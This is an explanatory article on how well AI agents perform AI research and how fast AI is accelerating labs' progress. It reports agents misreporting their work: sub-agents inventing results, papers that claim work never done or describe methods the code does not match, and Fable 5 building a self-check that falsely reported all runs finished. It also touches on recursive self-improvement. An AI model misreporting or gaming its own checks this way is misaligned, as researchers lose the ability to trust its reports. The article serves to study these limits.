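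Both agents ran Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credits, rented graphics cards and web access. Each could also get reviews of its drafts from a sub-agent and three outside AI tools. The team fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline from five days to six and asked for a more readable final draft, but did not help with the research.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that regenerates every result. This surprised the team's collaborators. Of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand, 9 had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own.

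Even so, the authors clearly rejected both papers. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6 and called its methodological choices "bizarre". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. The agent had tested a few signals from inside TabPFN, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

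### Five kinds of failure

Kirgis and colleagues traced the poor papers to five problems in the agents' logs. One was poor judgement about what counts as good evidence. The Personas agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list. This measure was close to circular because a model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary.

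The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. The reviewing sub-agent never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents needed to redesign the experiment, but they mostly added caveats or narrowed their claims. Africa observed that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

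Neither agent started over. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within its first 14 hours, then spent the remaining time, over 100 hours, on a paper about why they fail. It could have used a sub-agent with an empty history to look for a new idea, but the agents rarely used sub-agents this way. The task required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had failed, which may have encouraged it to write about the failed approaches.

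The agents also used their time and money poorly. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Agents in RECLAIM also stopped early, with computing time left.

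Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit onto a tenth page, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used the paid review it had been given. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these lapses partly to compaction.

The team found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their experiments to make the papers look better. Sub-agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

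### How much two cases can show

Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that succeeded on half of all such questions would fail both a quarter of the time. The logs are more informative than the two grades because they show the same mistakes in both runs.

The reviewers may also have been too harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But a circular measure is a fault no matter who reviews the paper, and the agents' own AI reviewer also rejected every draft. One of the outside tools, however, recommended accepting some early drafts.

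The study did not test human researchers under the same limits. The original research took months, so a skilled researcher with only six days might also have produced a weak paper. More time alone would probably not have helped these agents much, since they didn't use all the time and money they had.

The scaffold could also have caused the poor results. A bug in it forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and each restart lost some of the agent's history. To check this, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It used real data that had shifted over time or between settings, while the first agent had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But its experiments were again too small, and it also ended with a negative result and no new method.

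Newer models have since overtaken both. Kirgis and colleagues planned follow-ups with Opus 5 and Fable 5, and two of the study's leaders promised regular shadow evaluations in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay for AI as Normal Technology. None of this work seems to have come out by early December 2026.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of newer models. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents received these conditions and the original papers, code and data, and had no time limit. None of the 135 papers they wrote met every condition.

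In 114 of the papers, the judge found at least one breach of research integrity, such as a described method that didn't match the code or a claim about work the agent had never done. GPT-6 Astra had none in 11 of its 15 papers, and Opus 5.5 had none in four. Opus 4.8, the model from the shadow evaluations, had at least one in every paper. The newest models are therefore much better at reporting their work accurately, though GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have favoured its own papers.

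The score of zero partly reflects strict grading. One missing file was enough to fail a paper, and 128 papers lacked a required file or record, such as a plan dated before the experiments. Only 83 missed a scientific target. GPT-6 Astra came close on four of its 15 papers, meeting at least 90% of the scientists' success conditions.

Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the trajectories and found that agents checked their own work too leniently in 58. Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of its schedule. It then built its completeness check from the same schedule, so the check reported that all 41 runs were finished.

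### Single steps in a real project

Researchers also test agents on single steps of projects already under way. For *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) built 75 tasks from recorded sessions in which researchers had used agents on their own projects. They cut each session off at one of the researcher's requests and restored the project's files as they stood at that moment, including outdated drafts and failed attempts. The agent gets the request, the files and a summary of the earlier decisions that still apply. It may have to plan an experiment, repair a script or restructure a paper.

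A model judge checks about 16 yes-or-no items per task, and the agent succeeds only if every item passes. These results are from November 2026, with three attempts per task:

| Model | Tasks with every item passed | Average share of items passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66.2% | 92.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 56.9% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 39.6% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 37.8% | 85.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30.7% | 86.7% |
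| Kimi K3 | 28.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.8% | 79.7% |

GPT-6.1 Sol ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code, so the scaffold may explain some of its lead. In 47 of its 76 failed attempts, it missed only one or two items.

A small error can still ruin the result. In one task, the agent had to repair the training of CylindFormer, a model that matches photographs with 3D scans. Two runs got the training going again, and someone who watched only the training log would have accepted both, but only one passed all 20 items. The other had changed the loss function and the way the program labels overlapping regions, so it was no longer training the method in the paper.

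Agents often missed requirements that the current request didn't repeat. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 each passed about 69% of tasks when Lin and colleagues counted only the stated deliverables and general professional standards. When they added requirements from earlier decisions and the project's files, the rates fell to 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4%. Adding requirements always lowers a strict score, but here it also separated three models that had scored about the same.

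Designing and running experiments were harder for the models than coding. On average, they passed all the design items in 59% of the tasks that had any, all the execution items in 57%, and all the coding items in 71%. Tasks had about as many design items as coding items, so the lower score for design isn't just a result of having more items to pass.

The exact success rates depend on the judge. On a subset of tasks, two other model judges agreed with each other on 93% of the items. Each task has 16 items, so even 7% disagreement could change many final verdicts. Lin and colleagues have not yet compared the judge with independent human graders.

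In ARE-bench, a person has already chosen the project and the next step. If GPT-6.1 Sol had to complete five such steps in a row without correction, and its successes were independent, it would get all five right about 13% of the time. A researcher who checks each step can prevent most of this loss.

### Why mathematics went differently

These results seem hard to reconcile with AI's results in mathematics, where it solved several famous open problems in 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, less time than each agent had in the shadow evaluations.

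One likely explanation is that a computer can check a proof. Ding and colleagues describe proof assistants, which verify every step of a formal proof, as the clearest case of a reliable check on an agent's work. An agent can't get an incomplete proof accepted by adding a caveat. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers also kept rejecting the drafts, but the agents could respond by weakening their claims and still submit a paper.

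A reliable check also makes it useful to run thousands of attempts. If each of 10,000 independent attempts at a proof has a 0.1% chance of success, at least one is almost certain to succeed, and the checker will find the valid proofs. Extra attempts help much less when nobody can reliably recognise the successes. Suppose agents write 10,000 research papers, of which ten are good, and a reviewer accepts every good paper and 5% of the bad ones. The reviewer accepts about 510 papers, and only 2% of them are good.

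Checkable answers may be only part of the explanation, because the Navier–Stokes agents also started with a precise question that mathematicians had already judged important. A proof assistant can confirm that a proof is valid, but it can't determine which theorems are worth proving. For the leafnet researcher's question about backgrounds, someone must first decide what would count as an answer.

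The mathematical results also make it hard to argue that AI systems generally lack creativity or can't abandon a failed approach, because a difficult proof usually requires creativity and a willingness to change approach. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether their agents lacked creativity or became locked into an early idea. The two efforts also differed greatly in scale and used different models, so some of the gap in their results may come from computing power and model ability.

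## What these abilities imply for the pace of AI research

Rerunning code is a small part of producing better models, so an agent that can rerun almost any working repository will not necessarily speed up AI research. People reproduced papers 2.11 times as fast with an agent, but the effect on a whole research project depends on how much of it is similar work.

### From faster tasks to faster projects

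Suppose a project to improve leafnet takes ten weeks. The researcher spends five of them setting up, writing and debugging code, and the other five waiting for training runs, reading results and deciding what to try next. If an agent makes the coding 2.11 times as fast, it takes 2.4 weeks instead of five. The rest still takes five weeks, so the whole project takes 7.4 weeks, which is 1.36 times as fast as before.

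The general formula, which programmers call Amdahl's law, is:

```
total speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − f) + f/s )
```

Here f is the share of the original time that went on the accelerated work, and s is the speed-up on that work. For the leafnet project:

```
f = 0.5, s = 2.11:       1 / (0.5 + 0.237) = 1.36
f = 0.5, s unlimited:    1 / (0.5 + 0)     = 2
```

Even an agent that wrote perfect code instantly would only double the project's speed, because the other five weeks of work would remain. Each further improvement in models therefore brings a smaller gain if it speeds up only the coding half. In METR's pilot, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. If a new model multiplied the coding speedup of 2.11 by the same factor, it would rise to 3.8, but the speedup for the whole project would rise only from 1.36 to 1.58.

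Extending agents to more of the work helps much more:

| Share of the work that agents accelerate | Speed-up needed on it to double the total |
|---|---|
| 50% | Unlimited |
| 60% | 6 |
| 80% | 2.7 |
| 95% | 2.1 |

A speed-up of 2.11 would double a laboratory's pace only if it applied to about 95% of the work.

### Compute, judgement and new kinds of work

The formula holds the rest of the project fixed, which can make its estimate too high or too low. Suppose the leafnet team's graphics cards can finish 100 training runs a week, and agents prepare 300. The team still gets only 100 results, so it gains only if it picks better runs than before. But if an agent makes the training script twice as fast, the same cards can finish 200 runs a week.

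Human judgement is harder to speed up, since agents choose evidence badly and rarely abandon a failing approach. It may even take longer, because people have more output to check. If colleagues spend one extra week reviewing the agent's code for leafnet, the total speed-up falls from 1.36 to 1.19.

Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. A researcher might have an agent test ten more augmentations overnight. If one of them helps, the formula leaves out that gain because the tests weren't part of the original project. Surveys of speed can instead overstate the gain by including extra tasks that have little value.

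Counts of code have the same problem. The Miami Herald reports Anthropic's statement that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what this implies for research. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build, and this other work used to take half of everyone's time, then output could at most double, however fast coding became. For output to rise eightfold, coding must previously have taken at least seven eighths of the time.

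That seems too high for a research laboratory, so the engineers are probably writing more code for each decision they make. Some of the extra code may replace slower work, and some may test ideas that were barely worth testing. The eightfold figure doesn't separate these uses, and it doesn't mean that research goes eight times as fast.

### The time horizon

Forecasts of automated research often start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is how long a skilled person needs, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

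METR hires people with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. Each model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for specification gaming. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It can take this form:

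```
p = 1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^k )
```

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon (the task length at which p is 50%), and k sets how steeply the curve falls. For a model with h = 4 hours and k = 1, the curve gives 80% on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon is therefore one hour.

The curve describes an average over many tasks, and trying a task again often doesn't help. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

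METR's testers start without knowing the code. An employee who already knows it might need far less time, so a two-hour horizon may represent less than two hours of that employee's work. Unlike most ordinary work, the tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do substantially worse when a person grades their work as a whole.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is almost a sevenfold increase per year. But the newest models failed few of the tasks, which makes their horizons hard to estimate. Suppose a model solves 90% of eight-hour tasks and the test has nothing longer. Solving the formula for h gives:

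```
h = 8 · 9^(1/k)

k = 1.5:    35 hours
k = 1:      72 hours
k = 0.7:   185 hours
```

When a model rarely fails, its results provide little information about k, so these very different horizons could all fit them. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Small errors in the analysis also matter more than they used to. METR (2026) describes a March correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

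In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the next version of METR's tests in November. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would probably take people far longer. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. But judgement lags behind coding. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

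### Twelve minutes of real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own employees' use of agents. Extending METR's measure with newer benchmark scores gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. By Naam's calculation, this is 133 times the horizon on real work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon inside Google (about 9 minutes). Comparing the same models on both measures narrows the gap to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

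Part of the gap may come from requests that nobody could complete, an objection that Naam discusses. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent must solve 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve above with k = 1, that halves the measured 80% horizon. If 19% are impossible, the agent must solve almost 99% of the others, and the horizon shrinks to a twentieth. Differences in how people estimate a task's length could also matter, since a colleague who knows the code needs less time than METR's testers would.

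In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with Naam's 12 minutes, because an agent may complete some tasks that last days and still fail more than one in five of those that last half an hour. Such an agent can help a researcher who can discard its bad attempts, but it can't yet run a long project alone.

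### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence about a whole laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives many of the details. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use models for free.

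METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The published estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

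Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gives an estimate of 1.4. METR suggests that earlier figures may have understated Anthropic's models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Another possible explanation is that other developers have accelerated less.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with other causes more important in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of that rise, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

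Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR's staff saw that evidence and had no financial reason to exaggerate, so the estimate deserves more weight than a company's own announcement, but less than a published experiment that others could repeat.

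### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because training uses more compute and because researchers find better methods, which get more out of the same compute. The two effects multiply, so their growth rates add. Suppose better methods used to supply a share w of the growth, and training compute keeps growing as before. To double the total, methods must then improve faster by this factor:

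```
(1 + w) / w

w = 1/2:    3
w = 2/3:    2.5
```

This matches Cotra's rough figure of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

```
rate of finding methods = √(labour × experiment compute)
```

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, making research 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, because the labour needed rises with the square of the speedup. New methods also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates perhaps ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

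The result depends heavily on the weights assumed for labour and compute. Making methods improve 2.5 times as fast takes 6.3 times as much labour if the weights are equal, 3.7 times as much if labour has a weight of 0.7 and compute 0.3, and 21 times as much if those weights are reversed. Nobody has measured these weights well. This model also lets extra labour make up for scarce compute without limit, whereas the bottleneck formula sets a limit.

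The staff's figure adds little support. People in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey from early 2026 for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

No controlled study has found a gain close to tenfold. The 2.11 figure comes from people who used GPT-5.4 and ran one agent at a time. Anthropic's researchers have stronger internal models and can run many agents at once, so their gain could well be larger. AI may also have contributed less to the acceleration than METR thinks. A randomised trial inside a laboratory, with its current models, would be far more informative than either calculation.

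### Other explanations for the doubling

A single large jump can look like a steeper trend, but it need not happen again. The forum commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. That would be a smaller acceleration than METR estimated.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Including the unreleased internal models makes that argument harder to defend. It also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

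Progress can also speed up because of a new training method. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On three measures, these models showed a one-time jump and improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer by then, so Epoch AI can't separate the causes.

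METR's comparison period already includes the first year of reasoning models, so the arrival of those models can't account for the whole doubling since October 2025. Further gains from the same methods could account for some of it, and METR also allows for causes other than AI in late 2025.

### Thresholds and statements from the laboratories

Anthropic has a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra summarises the policy, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's automation of research, rather than more compute or other inputs, could plausibly be the cause.

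In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

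In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from the policy and METR's assessment that the company has already crossed it. The policy also counts progress that Anthropic only expects, so the company could meet the threshold before anyone has measured a doubling.

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI systems do a growing share of its development work. If this trend went far enough, an AI system could design and build its own successor without people, which is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic said that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

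OpenAI was more cautious about overall speed in its September account. Its researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but the company expects overall progress to speed up by less because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up a system. OpenAI's second account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), separates inputs such as agent use from outputs such as experiments and an index of model capability. The distinction is useful because a laboratory can greatly increase its use of agents without improving its models any faster.

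According to Naam, OpenAI has published the most detailed data on how its own staff use agents, and Google is starting to do the same. Anthropic has released less, so outsiders can't yet compare the length of tasks agents can complete on benchmarks with the real work they do at the company.

### Whether the acceleration would feed on itself

If AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier after METR's assessment. They now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

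Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates that forecast from the claim that progress will then accelerate without limit. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps: more capable models have to supply more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort even if compute stays fixed, and the extra effort has to produce more capable models. If any step is weak, the loop slows.

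Davidson takes METR's result as strong evidence that better models supply much more labour, but only slight evidence about the step that depends on compute. If extra labour has already doubled the pace of progress, compute can't be as strict a bottleneck as some economists have argued. It could still become one as research speeds up further, because a laboratory that can do ten times as much work with the same graphics cards may soon run out of experiments that those cards can support. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, which more labour can't replace.

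Current models still seem to need human researchers. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. A speedrun has a fixed metric, so doing well on one is only weak evidence that a model can choose good research directions.

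METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed a shortage of compute or of human judgement.
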